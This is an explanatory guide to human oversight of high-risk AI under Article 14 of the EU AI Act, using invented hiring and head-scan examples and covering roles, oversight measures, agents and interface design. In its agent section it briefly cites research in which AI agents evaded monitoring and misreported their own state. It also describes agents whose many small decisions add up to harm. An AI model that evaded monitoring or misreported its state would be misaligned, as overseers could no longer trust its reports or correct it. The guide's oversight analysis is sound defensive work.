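# Human oversight of high-risk AI under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, and providers' incentives to comply

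## What Article 14 requires, of whom and from when

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose to health, safety and fundamental rights. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and imposes few or no duties for most systems. High-risk AI systems fall between these two groups and may go on sale only if they meet product requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and documentation.

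Article 14 requires the organisation that makes a high-risk AI system to build it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is running. The hope is that a person will notice when the system goes wrong and step in before anyone is harmed.

Two invented examples illustrate the task. In the hiring example, a company with a turnover of 20 million euros sells a tool that screens CVs. One employer that uses it gets 20,000 applications a year. The tool recommends rejecting 14,000 of them, and 700 of those rejections, one in twenty, are wrong. In the head-scan example, a hospital uses a tool that flags bleeding on head scans and sometimes misses it. Someone who checks only after a warning will miss both kinds of error, because a rejected applicant gets no further consideration and a scan without a flag looks the same whether the tool was right or wrong.

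### How a system becomes high-risk

Classification starts from the maker's intended purpose for the system, as described in the instructions for use, sales material and technical documentation. Terms of service that rule out high-risk uses do not keep a system out of the high-risk category if the company's marketing promotes those uses, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Two annexes to the Act then determine whether the intended purpose makes the system high-risk.

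Annex III is a closed list of uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The hiring example falls under employment. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview page lists CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of a high-risk use.

Annex I lists EU product-safety laws. An AI system is high-risk by this route if it is a product under one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product, and that law requires an independent body to assess the product before sale. Medical devices are on the list, so the head-scan example falls under this route. The law firm Taylor Wessing regards the point as settled since May 2026, when the EU's legislators agreed on the AI Omnibus. The Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, has been in force since 27 July 2026. It amended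 the AI Act and postponed its high-risk rules. It also narrowed the definition of a safety component, so software that only adds convenience or improves performance no longer counts unless its failure would endanger health and safety. This change does not exempt the head-scan tool, because missing a brain bleed would endanger the patient's health.

Annex III has an exit that Annex I lacks. Under Article 6(3), a provider may treat a listed system as not high-risk if the system

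- performs a narrow procedural task;
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detects patterns in past human decisions, or deviations from them, without replacing or influencing those decisions unless a person properly reviews them; or
- prepares material for a later assessment.

Software that turns scanned forms into text or finds duplicates can qualify. The CV-screening tool does not qualify because it recommends an outcome in each case, which goes beyond preparation. It also profiles applicants, meaning that it automatically processes their personal data to evaluate something about them, in this case their suitability for a job. The Act does not let any system that profiles people use the exit.

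Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, leaving the final decision to a recruiter does not take the tool out of the high-risk class. The class depends on the system's purpose, which a person checking the output does not change. Human involvement matters only as evidence that the system's task is procedural or preparatory. In one of the Commission's examples, a tool that scores and ranks candidates is high-risk even though recruiters can review and override the ranking, because its scores are a primary input to the decision. The opposite reading would also defeat the law's purpose, because adding a reviewer, even one who approved every output, would remove Article 14's duty to make review effective.

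The guidelines are still a draft, and they are not binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The European Commission published them on 19 May 2026. According to the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, it then extended the consultation to 23 July and said it would publish a final version by the end of the year. None had appeared by early December. A provider classifying a system now can expect the details to change, but a reversal on human involvement would be surprising because that point follows directly from the structure of Article 6.

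### Provider, deployer and overseer

The provider is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. Article 3 defines both terms, and the Omnibus did not change either definition. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows this. The overseer is the natural person the deployer assigns to human oversight. The Act has no defined term for this person, although much of Article 14 is about them.

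In the hiring example, the software company is the provider, the employer is the deployer, and the recruiter who reads the tool's recommendations is the overseer. In the head-scan example, the same roles belong to the manufacturer, the hospital and a radiologist. One organisation can be both provider and deployer, as when a hospital builds a tool for its own wards and puts it into service under its own name.

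Under Article 25, a deployer takes on the provider's obligations if it puts its own name on a high-risk AI system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The last is the easiest to do unintentionally. An employer that uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants may become the provider of a high-risk AI system and have to meet all of Article 14's requirements. The chatbot's original maker must then help by providing information and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that its product was not to be turned into a high-risk system.

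Article 14 is a requirement on the system's design, so the provider has to meet it before the system goes on sale. The division of labour is awkward because the provider must equip overseers whom it does not employ and will mostly never meet, while the deployer, which has its own duties under Article 26, chooses those people and sets their working conditions.

### The five paragraphs of Article 14

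The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the full text as it stood on 27 July 2026. Paragraph 1 requires providers to design and develop high-risk AI systems, including their interfaces, so that natural persons can oversee them effectively during use. Testing before release, however thorough, does not by itself meet this requirement.

Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. The paragraph covers both normal use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use outside the intended purpose that results from predictable human behaviour. Suppose the instructions for the CV-screening tool call for a recruiter to look at each rejection. The provider can foresee that some recruiters, short of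 time, will accept the rejections in bulk, and its oversight measures must account for this.

Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The provider may build measures into the system where technically feasible, such as a screen that shows why the tool rejected an applicant. It may also, or instead, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as having a second recruiter reread a sample of rejected CVs. The provider must still identify those measures before the system goes on sale.

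Paragraph 4 is the longest and the most practical. It lists five things that the provider must enable the overseer to do. Applied to the two examples, they might look like this:

| The overseer must be able to | Hiring example | Head-scan example |
|---|---|---|
| (a) understand the system's relevant capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | The recruiter knows that the tool misjudges CVs with career breaks | The radiologist knows which bleeds the tool tends to miss |
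| (b) stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much | The recruiter knows that a "reject" label can colour their own reading of a CV | The radiologist does not relax when a scan has no flag |
| (c) interpret the output correctly | The recruiter knows whether a score compares the applicant with other applicants or with the job description | The radiologist reads a missing flag as "nothing found" and not as "no bleeding" |
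| (d) decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The recruiter puts a rejected applicant back on the shortlist | The radiologist reports a bleed that the tool did not flag |
| (e) intervene in the system's operation or bring it to a halt in a safe state | The recruiter stops the screening when rejections suddenly jump, and no application gets lost | The radiologist switches the tool off and the scans return to the ordinary queue |

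These duties apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", so not every system needs every item in full. Some items are also much more specific than others. An inspector can easily check whether a system has a stop button, but could disagree at length with the provider over whether an overseer has been enabled to understand the system "properly". Point (b) is a surprisingly weak duty, because it obliges the provider to help the overseer stay aware of automation bias but not to reduce that bias.

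Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification systems, which identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their features with a database. A face-recognition camera at a stadium entrance is a typical example. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have each verified it separately. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, even though a false match in these fields can lead to a person being detained.

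The Commission's 2021 proposal used the term "user" for the deployer and mentioned the overseer's competence, training and authority only in a non-binding recital, whereas the adopted Act requires the deployer to ensure all three. The Omnibus did not change Article 14, as the official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

### Why "effective" is the hard word

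The Act does not define effective oversight. The list in paragraph 4 helps, but a provider could supply all five items and the recruiter could still approve 14,000 rejections without scrutiny, 700 of them wrong. Paragraph 1 requires a system that people *can* oversee effectively and does not guarantee that they will, so a provider does not break the law merely because an overseer misses something. The legal threshold lies somewhere between supplying the five items and ensuring that overseers catch every error. Once harmonised standards for oversight exist, systems that meet them will be presumed to comply, but in a dispute a court will have to decide what "effective" means.

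*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), written by computer scientists, philosophers, psychologists and lawyers, is the most careful attempt so far to define effective human oversight. Under Article 14(2), the purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, so the paper defines an overseer as effective when they are in a position to reduce it. It sets out four conditions for this, all of which must hold.

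Causal power means that the overseer can make a real difference to the system or its effects. How much is needed depends on the setting. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for a tool that assesses university applications, the overseer may only need to be able to set aside a recommendation and report the problem to the provider. Pseudo-options, such as a stop button that does not work or a procedure in which everyone ignores the overseer's objections, do not count. The recruiter's override button is also a pseudo-option if the employer's software sends out rejection letters before the recruiter has opened the list.

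Epistemic access means that the overseer knows enough, though not necessarily everything, about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions are available to them and what each would lead to. This is the hard condition for the recruiter to meet, because the 700 wrong rejections look much like the 13,300 right ones.

Self-control means that the overseer can decide on a course of action and follow it through. Exhaustion and boredom undermine it. Sterz and colleagues describe a person supervising a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind will inevitably wander. They conclude that such oversight is ineffective however good the controls are. The recruiter would need more than 230 hours a year to read 14,000 rejections at one minute each.

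Fitting intentions means that the overseer wants to reduce the risk. A racist who supervises a university admission system could use the override to mark down applicants of colour, and their oversight would then be ineffective despite their power, knowledge and self-control. A conflict of roles is a more ordinary obstacle. A recruiter whose manager judges them on filling posts quickly has little reason to reopen rejected applications, even when a few of the rejections look unfair.

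Article 14 covers these conditions unevenly. Points (d) and (e) of paragraph 4 support causal power and self-control. Points (a) and (c) support epistemic access, and point (b), on automation bias, bears on both knowledge and self-control. Fitting intentions have hardly any counterpart in the text, which regulates conduct and not motives. Sterz and colleagues also find gaps in the list, which includes automation bias but omits tiredness, motivation and every other bias. It also requires the overseer to understand the system's output but does not mention its input. A recruiter may interpret a tool's score correctly and still be misled if they cannot see that the tool misread the CV's layout.

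Their overview lists sixteen factors that help or hinder oversight. The five that belong to the technical design, such as options to intervene and outputs that people can interpret, affect only causal power and epistemic access. The other two conditions, self-control and fitting intentions, depend on the overseer's training and character and on how the deployer organises the job. Yet Article 14 binds the provider. If these four conditions are the right ones, it also follows, though they do not say so, that even excellent engineering by the provider can secure only two of them. For the other two, the provider must specify measures and rely on the deployer to carry them out.

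The definition requires the overseer to have "sufficient" causal power and "sufficient" knowledge, but how much is sufficient in a given setting is deliberately left open. If a recruiter misses a wrong rejection, one can always say afterwards that the recruiter did not know enough. The four conditions are therefore useful for finding out why oversight failed or what a design is missing, but a provider cannot use them to determine whether catching 400 of the 700 wrong rejections would satisfy the law. No court has had to decide that, because the duty does not yet apply.

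### When the duties start

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2027 for Annex I systems. The AI Omnibus moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, partly because the harmonised standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates. The provider of the CV-screening tool therefore has about a year left to comply, and the maker of the head-scan tool has about twenty months.

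For Annex I products, what the duty will require is less certain than when it will apply. Under a new Article 2(13), the Commission may limit how Articles 9 to 15, including Article 14, apply to products whose own safety law already protects people at least as well. It has to adopt the detailed rules by 2 August 2027, a year before the head-scan tool must comply. Machinery is already treated separately, and the main technical requirements for AI with a safety function in a machine will be in the Machinery Regulation, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a notice from a French body concerned with occupational risks.

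Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk AI system already on the market before a cut-off date only if its design changes significantly after that date. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. The European Commission's draft guidelines give the cut-off as 2 August 2026, but they predate the adoption of the Omnibus, so a provider that plans to rely on this rule should check the date in the amended Act.

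## Choosing oversight measures for a system

Before a high-risk AI system goes on sale, its provider has to decide who will check the system's outputs, when, and what they can do about an error. Article 14 does not list approved measures, so each provider has to choose its own and be ready to defend them.

Two draft European standards set out an order for this work, though neither is mandatory. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft prEN 18228, covers risk management in general. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the draft prEN 18229-3 as published by the German standards body DIN, covers human oversight in any sector. (Older guidance cites prEN 18229-1, which then also covered oversight.) DIN sells the oversight draft from 105.20 euros, but the table of contents is free. Its headings run from risk scenarios and the "reaction timeframe" to the selection and documentation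 of measures, overload, and the review of oversight assignments. The headings do not show what the draft requires, so a provider that wants to rely on it has to buy it.

### The procedure in five steps

1. List the ways the system can cause harm. Article 9 requires providers to manage risk throughout the system's life, and this list is the starting point. It covers foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, and the provider estimates how probable and how severe each harm is. "The tool rejects good applicants" is too vague to act on. "The tool scores career breaks too low, and a hurried recruiter accepts the rejections in bulk" identifies a fault, a human reaction and a moment to step in. Article 9 also puts redesign before supervision. If the tool misreads two-column CVs, the provider should repair it before asking recruiters to look out for them.

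2. Ask how quickly a person would have to react. The time runs from the wrong output to the point where nobody can undo the harm. A recruiter may have days, while a radiologist may have minutes. An insulin pump that adjusts the dose while the patient sleeps may leave no time at all. The provider can sometimes lengthen the interval: if the CV-screening tool holds every rejection letter for five working days, the recruiter gains five days.

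3. Choose a type of measure that fits the reaction time. A monthly review will not help a patient who needs surgery today.

4. Check the overseer's workload. Rereading all 14,000 rejections in the hiring example at five minutes each would take almost 1,170 hours a year, well over half of a full-time job. If the employer does not have those hours, the measure exists only on paper and the provider has to go back to step 3.

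5. Record the reasons, including the options that the provider turned down and why.

For the last two steps, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a template developed from a research seminar on human oversight. It covers the task, the system, the people and the organisation, and then how overseers monitor, assess risk, decide and intervene. The questions behind it are a good test of any proposed measure. Does the overseer have the right information, will they notice it, and will they interpret it correctly? Can they act, and is the intervention available at that moment? When the researchers filled in the template for a hiring system, they found that two designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other. A provider could easily miss this if it recorded only that two people were responsible.

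The procedure does not determine how much risk may remain. The CEN-CENELEC draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels. The provider of the CV-screening tool therefore has to decide how many wrong rejections it will tolerate, and it should do so before it knows how many would remain with its preferred measure in place.

### Three types of measure

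The oversight draft sorts measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring.

In retrospective review, a person examines outputs after the system has produced them, and usually after they have taken effect. The reviewer is not under time pressure and can see patterns that no single case shows, such as a higher rejection rate for older applicants. But review often comes too late for the person affected, and it catches few individual errors if the reviewer only takes a sample. A random tenth of the 14,000 rejections would contain about 70 of the 700 wrong ones, so even a perfect reviewer would miss about 630. Sampling is much better at finding causes. If half of those 70 applicants had career breaks, the provider knows what to repair, and the repair could help hundreds of people.

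In alert-triggered intervention, software checks for set conditions and notifies a person when one occurs. This directs limited attention to the cases that need it. Suppose alerts flagged 2,000 rejections, 350 of them wrong. The recruiter could read them in about 167 hours, and more than one in six would be an error, compared with one in twenty among all rejections. However, alerts work only for failures that someone has foreseen and the software can recognise. The head-scan tool cannot raise an alert about a bleed it has missed. Too many false alarms also lead people to ignore real ones.

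Under continuous monitoring, a person follows the system as it works and can step in at any moment. It suits harms that develop quickly and that nobody can fully specify in advance. Air traffic controllers work this way with software that predicts flight paths, since aircraft cannot stop in mid-air while they investigate. It is also the most expensive type of oversight, and Gaube and colleagues point out that people are bad at watching passively for long periods. A provider should therefore choose it only when no other type allows a fast enough reaction, or when the overseer is actively doing the task anyway.

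Most systems will need more than one type of oversight measure, because alerts deal with failures the provider already knows about, and the provider learns about other failures through review.

### Layers and goals of oversight

The type of measure determines when a person carries out oversight. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into three layers according to who carries it out and what they examine.

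In the real-time layer, people deal with single outputs before they cause harm, as when a radiologist corrects an error in one patient's report. In the systemic layer, people review many cases over days or weeks and change the system or how it is used. For example, a technician might notice the tool's accuracy drifting and have it retrained. In the compliance layer, people such as a hospital's compliance officer or an outside regulator enforce legal and contractual duties. These are roles, so one person can fill several. People in each layer also have to pass information to the others. A recruiter who overrides the same kind of rejection every week has found a pattern that a technician needs to know about. If the provider supplies an override button but no way to report the problem, it has covered only the real-time layer.

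The goals of oversight can also be more or less ambitious. The least demanding is handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Error detection requires the person to spot a wrong output from a system that appears to be working normally. Synergy is harder still, because the person must overrule the system when it is wrong and trust it when it is right, ideally so that the two together do better than either alone.

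The provider should state which goal a measure is meant to achieve, because a measure that achieves one goal may not achieve another. In the hospital, a procedure for server failures achieves handover but does not help anyone find a missed bleed. Article 14 aims to prevent or minimise risk, so it does not require synergy. But handover alone would leave all 700 wrong rejections in place, so error detection is the realistic minimum for both examples.

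### In the loop, on the loop and in command

Sales material and guidance often use older terms from the ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote for the European Commission in 2019. With a human in the loop, the process cannot finish unless a person actively takes part. With a human on the loop, the process runs by itself while a person monitors it. A human in command controls the system as a whole, including whether to use it, but may not follow individual cases. In its guidance, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), calls the same three approaches human participation, control and command. It notes that human intervention in every decision is often neither possible nor desirable, and that the less a person can oversee a system, the more checking and governance the system needs.

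These labels describe a person's position but give little indication of whether the oversight works. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define the distinction causally. A person is in the loop if the output needs their contribution, and on the loop if they stand outside the main chain of causes but can prevent or change the output. They class the oversight that the law requires as a demanding form of being on the loop, in which the person must be genuinely prepared and able to intervene. For example, a recruiter who must click to release each rejection is in the loop, but isn't overseeing the system if they click without reading.

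Krzysztof Wojdyło of the Polish law firm Wardyński & Partners argues in *Human oversight of AI systems*, published in In Principle, that Article 14 generally does not prescribe one of these models. He finds a duty to keep a human in the loop only in special cases, such as remote biometric identification. For other high-risk systems, he recommends a human in command as the baseline, plus a human on the loop.

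Wojdyło reads the options in Article 14(4)(d), from not using the system to reversing its output, as alternatives. If reversal were compulsory in every case, the Act would ban every system with irreversible outputs, which he considers implausible. On this reading, where reversal is impossible, the overseer must see every case before the output takes effect, so that they can decide against using the system. His example is software that monitors several thousand students during an exam and removes those it classifies as cheating. A removed student has lost the exam, so a person must examine each case before the removal. Where reversal is possible, he would accept later review of selected cases, such as those that people contest, ideally with periodic checks of other results.

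No court has confirmed this reading, and Wojdyło concedes that it would be very difficult to apply to some systems, such as those that run critical infrastructure. He accepts that real oversight may slow operation. Still, providers can use the rule as a default: the harder an output is to undo, the earlier a person has to see it and the fewer cases that person may skip.

### When to leave a measure to the deployer

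Article 9 requires providers to reduce risk through design first, then to add controls for the risks that design cannot remove, and to give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. Article 14(3) does not rank built-in measures above those left to the deployer, but a provider that leaves the deployer to do by hand what simple code could do reliably will find that choice hard to justify.

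Some measures depend on things only the deployer controls, such as staff, working hours and authority. The provider can design the CV-screening tool to hold back rejection letters, but only the employer can assign a second recruiter to reread a sample. The provider may leave this review to the employer, but it should then consider what happens if the employer skips it. If the result could be serious, the provider can build in a safeguard, such as having the tool stop issuing rejections until someone has reread the month's sample.

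Lawyers disagree about whether the Act requires deployers to carry out the oversight measures that providers specify. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that Article 26 does not clearly oblige them to. Wojdyło thinks it does, because deployers must follow the instructions for use and those instructions must describe the oversight measures. His reading fits the purpose of the Act better, but until a court or the Commission settles the point, a provider should not let control of a severe risk depend entirely on that reading. The oversight draft has separate headings for the conditions on deployer-implemented measures and for "limitations on residual risk", so a provider that plans to rely on such measures should read those clauses first.

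### The choice for the two examples

Applied to the two examples, the procedure might produce the following measures.

| Harm | Time to react | Measure | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The CV-screening tool scores career breaks too low | Until the rejection letter goes out | An alert sends these rejections to a recruiter, and letters wait five working days | Provider builds the alert and the delay; employer supplies the recruiter's time |
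| The CV-screening tool makes errors that nobody foresaw | Until someone else gets the job | A recruiter rereads a random sample of the other rejections each month | Provider draws the sample; employer rereads it |
| Rejections jump after an update | Hours | An alert pauses the screening | Provider |
| The head-scan tool misses a bleed and the scan waits too long | Minutes to hours | A radiologist reads every scan within a fixed time, flagged or not | Hospital, with a built-in warning when a scan has waited too long |
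| A scan never reaches the head-scan tool | Minutes | An alert marks the scan "not analysed" | Provider |
| Accuracy falls after the hospital buys a new scanner | Weeks | A senior radiologist compares the tool's flags with final reports each month | Provider supplies the comparison; hospital reviews it |

For the employer, assume again that the alerts pick out 2,000 rejections, including 350 of the wrong ones, and that the recruiter also rereads 1,000 of the other 12,000 over the year. At five minutes each, reviewing these 3,000 rejections takes 250 hours, or about five hours a week. Spending one minute on each of the 14,000 rejections would take nearly as long, and the recruiter would be far less likely to judge any of them properly.

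The remaining risk is large. The sample would contain only about 29 of the other 350 wrong rejections, so even a recruiter who never made a mistake would leave more than 320 uncorrected. The provider has to compare that number with the limit it set at the start. If it exceeds the limit, the provider can improve the tool, widen the alerts or require more reading. Knowing the causes of the errors in the sample will help with the first two.

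Overseeing the tool adds little work for the hospital because its radiologists read the scans anyway, whereas the employer bought its tool precisely to avoid reading. The main danger is that the tool's flags change the order of the queue and an unflagged bleed waits behind less urgent cases. Software cannot warn about a bleed it failed to detect, but it can easily alert staff when a scan has waited too long. The most important measure is that radiologists keep reading the unflagged scans. A hospital might stop doing so to save time, and the provider has to treat that as foreseeable misuse.

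### Systems too fast or too complex to follow

Some systems act faster than a person can react, or do more than anyone can follow. DIN's table of contents for the standard includes a heading on the technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention, so the drafters evidently expect such cases.

AI agents are the hardest of these systems to choose oversight measures for. An agent pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision, choosing its own actions and using tools such as email. Like any other system, it is high-risk only if it falls under Annex I or Annex III. Suppose the provider in the hiring example replaces its screening tool with an agent that reads applications, emails questions to applicants, books interviews and sends rejections.

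Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 14(4) rests on two assumptions that fail for such agents. The first is that overseers can understand the system's behaviour as it happens. Agents may act at superhuman speed and interact with other agents, and people only partly understand how agents reach decisions. A provider that builds on another company's model may also lack the information it needs to explain the agent's behaviour. The second is that a person can halt the system or reverse what it has done. An emergency switch with automatic triggers works only if someone has specified the triggering events in advance, which is difficult for an agent that meets new situations. Reversal requires a safe earlier state to return to, and some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone.

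Harm may also come from a pattern of actions rather than any single one. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that manages a research leader's correspondence. It has a good reason for declining each meeting, but over a week it turns away mostly students who need supervision. A person who approved each action would probably miss the pattern, and having to approve every action would defeat the purpose of using an agent. Reviewing the totals afterwards would reveal the pattern, but only once students had lost out. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a similar case from a 2025 experiment by the AI company Anthropic. An agent running an office vending machine lost money through a series of small decisions, such as selling metal cubes below cost and granting discounts to employees who asked.

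These objections do not exempt agents from Article 14. A deployer can usually stop an agent by cutting off its access to email and other tools, but knowing when to do so and repairing what the agent has already done are much harder. The deployer also cannot safely rely on the agent's own reports. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) cites research in which agents learned to evade monitoring and misreport their own state. The stop function and the logs should therefore be outside the agent's control.

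One option is to require a person's approval at selected points. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) treats a person's logged decision to approve or reject a proposed action as exactly the kind of oversight the Act envisages. It adds that sending every action to a reviewer "satisfies the letter of Article 14 while defeating its purpose". An agent that handled forty items an hour would produce 320 requests in an eight-hour day, and the reviewer would soon approve them unread. Approval is worth the reviewer's time when an action is serious and hard to undo, such as rejecting an applicant. Even then, approvals are occasional, while agents work continuously and across departments. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) describes this mismatch in public bodies.

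Limits on an agent's permissions work however fast the agent acts, provided that software outside the agent enforces them. Baum and colleagues propose that the person responsible for the agent write down its purposes, what it may and may not do, the values it should weigh when the rules don't cover a case, and the conditions under which it must hand over to a human. The recruitment agent, for example, might have no access to applicants' social media and be required to hand over whenever someone mentions a disability. After each period of work, the responsible person inspects what the agent did and revises the limits. As in the correspondence example, the overall pattern of actions can still be wrong even when every action is within the limits.

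Automated monitors can catch some of those patterns as they form, for instance by pausing the agent when the rejection rate for one group starts to rise. But Article 14 requires oversight by natural persons, which Wojdyło reads to mean that machines may support the overseer but may not replace their awareness of what the system is doing. A monitor that alerts a recruiter fits this reading, but a second AI system that corrects the first without telling anyone does not count as human oversight, even if it is useful.

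The main legal uncertainty is whether limits set in advance count as oversight at all, because Article 14(1) requires that people can oversee a system while it is in use. Baum and colleagues answer that instructing an agent, letting it act and inspecting the result are all part of using it, and they match their requirements to points (a), (c), (d) and (e) of Article 14(4). Their argument is reasonable as long as the limits come with real opportunities to intervene, and they present advance limits only as an addition to intervention. The argument would be much weaker for a provider that supplied only a list of permissions. Baum and colleagues also leave open whether a deployer that writes its own limits might substantially modify the system and so become its provider under Article 25.

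The remaining option is not to deploy the system. Baum and colleagues conclude that if a high-risk agent cannot meet their requirements, its deployment should wait until it can, and they think the record of current agents suggests that they cannot. Their assessment of current agents may soon be out of date, but the conclusion that deployment should wait is harder to avoid, because Article 14 has no exception for systems that are too fast or too complex to oversee.

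A provider can often limit a system's autonomy without giving up the whole product. The recruitment agent could ask questions and book interviews freely within its permissions but hold its rejections in batches of 200. A recruiter would see each batch broken down by group and reason, and would reread the doubtful cases before releasing the batch. At 14,000 rejections a year, there would be 70 batches to review. If employers cannot spare someone to review them properly, the provider should not let the agent reject anyone.

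## Building the interface, the override and the stop function

Once a provider has chosen its oversight measures, it must build the screens, alerts and controls people will use to carry them out. Many deployed systems offer only a single review step or an approval screen, according to *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs* (2026). These show reviewers little of what the system is doing and give them little power to change it, which is unlikely to be enough for Article 14. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper on how far penalties can enforce oversight, interprets the article as requiring a person who can override the system, not merely one who is present.

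The Spanish supervisor AESIA gives concrete advice in two guides, on human oversight and on transparency. The oversight guide is not binding and dates from 10 December 2025, before the AI Omnibus, but its advice is still usable because the Omnibus left Article 14 unchanged. Both guides use the same two examples, an insulin pump and a system that decides on aid for families at risk of social exclusion. The European Commission has promised its own guidelines on meeting the high-risk requirements.

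### Showing limits, uncertainty and anomalies

Under Article 14(4)(a), the overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to notice when it goes wrong. A manual alone is not enough, because a recruiter halfway through a batch of CVs will not stop to consult it. The provider should show each known limit on the screen when it is relevant. For instance, when a CV contains a career break, the screen can show a warning that the tool tends to score such CVs too low.

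Gaube and colleagues list the display of uncertainty among the technical features that effective oversight may depend on. The certainty figures have to be calibrated, so that about nine in ten rejections marked "90% certain" are right. The provider can check this against past cases. But a tool can show high certainty and still be wrong, especially about a kind of case it has rarely encountered, so a display of uncertainty cannot replace the warnings about known limits.

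For monitoring, AESIA recommends providing information at three levels: the system's overall criteria, its treatment of groups of similar cases, and each individual case. The middle level is easy to leave out, but a simple chart of rejection rates by age group could show a recruiter patterns that are not visible in individual applications.

With alerts, the overseer does not have to watch the charts. In AESIA's pump example, an alarm warns a doctor that the next dose is unusual for a patient whose blood values have hardly changed. The doctor checks the dose, contacts the patient and opens a request with the provider. The alarm compares the output with earlier outputs for similar inputs, so it can catch some errors that the system makes with high confidence. The CV-screening tool could use the same method to alert the recruiter when it rejects someone whose qualifications match those of applicants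 it has recommended. A useful alert shows what is unusual, what it is being compared with, and what the recruiter can do about it.

AESIA also advises providers to set minimum values for the system's performance metrics, below which someone should retrain the system or stop it. The provider in the hiring example might decide that screening stops if more than one in ten rejections in the monthly sample are wrong. Because the threshold is fixed in advance, the employer does not have to debate whether the error rate justifies stopping the system while applicants wait.

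### Helping the overseer interpret an output

Point (c) requires that the overseer can interpret the output correctly, which depends largely on how the output is labelled. On a list of head scans, an empty field could mean that the tool found nothing, has not yet processed the scan, or could not read the file. The provider needs a separate label for each.

AESIA recommends counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have had to be different for the output to change. In its aid example, a family learns that it would have received aid if its application had included the details of a dependent relative, which reveals a gap in the input. In hiring, the screen might show that the tool would have recommended an interview if the applicant had three years of experience instead of one. A recruiter who can see three years on the CV then knows that the tool misread it. This partly answers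 the objection by Sterz and colleagues that Article 14 mentions the system's output but not its input. A provider should not assume that explanations lead people to catch more errors, because that is an empirical question.

Explanations also have to suit their readers. AESIA distinguishes technicians, the deployer's staff and the people the decision affects, and advises providers to leave out anything that would expose private data or help an attacker. For example, a refusal letter to a family should not reveal each relative's detailed finances.

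AESIA's advice to choose the simplest model that is accurate enough is more debatable. For both of its examples, it picks decision trees and linear regression, whose workings people can read directly, and rules out neural networks. This may suit a tool that scores a few facts from a form, but it does not help the maker of the head-scan tool, because modern image analysis relies on neural networks. For such systems, AESIA mentions methods that build a simpler model to imitate the original, but it concedes that they do not make the original fully transparent. The explanation describes the imitation, which may differ from the real system in exactly the unusual cases where the overseer needs help.

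### Disregard, override, reverse and halt

Point (d) covers the power to disregard, override or reverse an output, and point (e) covers the power to intervene in the system or halt it. DIN's table of contents for the draft oversight standard lists each of these functions under a separate heading. A provider that builds only one or two of them will leave some errors without a remedy.

Disregarding an output means deciding without it. Suppose a patient moved during a head scan and the image is blurred. The tool detects nothing, but the radiologist cannot tell whether there is a bleed. The radiologist has no better result to enter and nothing to undo, and stopping the tool would make it unavailable for every other patient, so they ignore the result and order a new scan. The provider must ensure that the ignored result has no further effect, such as keeping the patient at the back of the queue.

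An override replaces the system's output with the overseer's own decision before the output takes effect. In AESIA's insulin pump example, the system proposes a dose and a doctor confirms or adjusts it. If the proposed dose is wrong, disregarding it or halting the pump leaves the patient without insulin, and nobody can take back a dose after the injection. The provider therefore has to build a field for entering a corrected dose and make sure the pump receives that dose instead of the proposed one.

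Reversal undoes an output that has already taken effect. When a recruiter finds a wrong rejection in the monthly sample, the letter may have gone out weeks earlier. It is then too late to disregard or override the rejection, and a halt would protect only later applicants. The provider therefore has to keep the application and its earlier status so that the recruiter can reopen it, put the applicant back on the shortlist and send a correction.

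A halt stops the system itself. Suppose a faulty update makes the tool reject every two-column CV on a deadline day, when it is processing several hundred applications an hour. A recruiter who needs five minutes per case can override only twelve an hour, so they have to stop the tool. The provider should let them halt screening for one vacancy as well as for the whole company, because people hesitate to press a button that stops everything.

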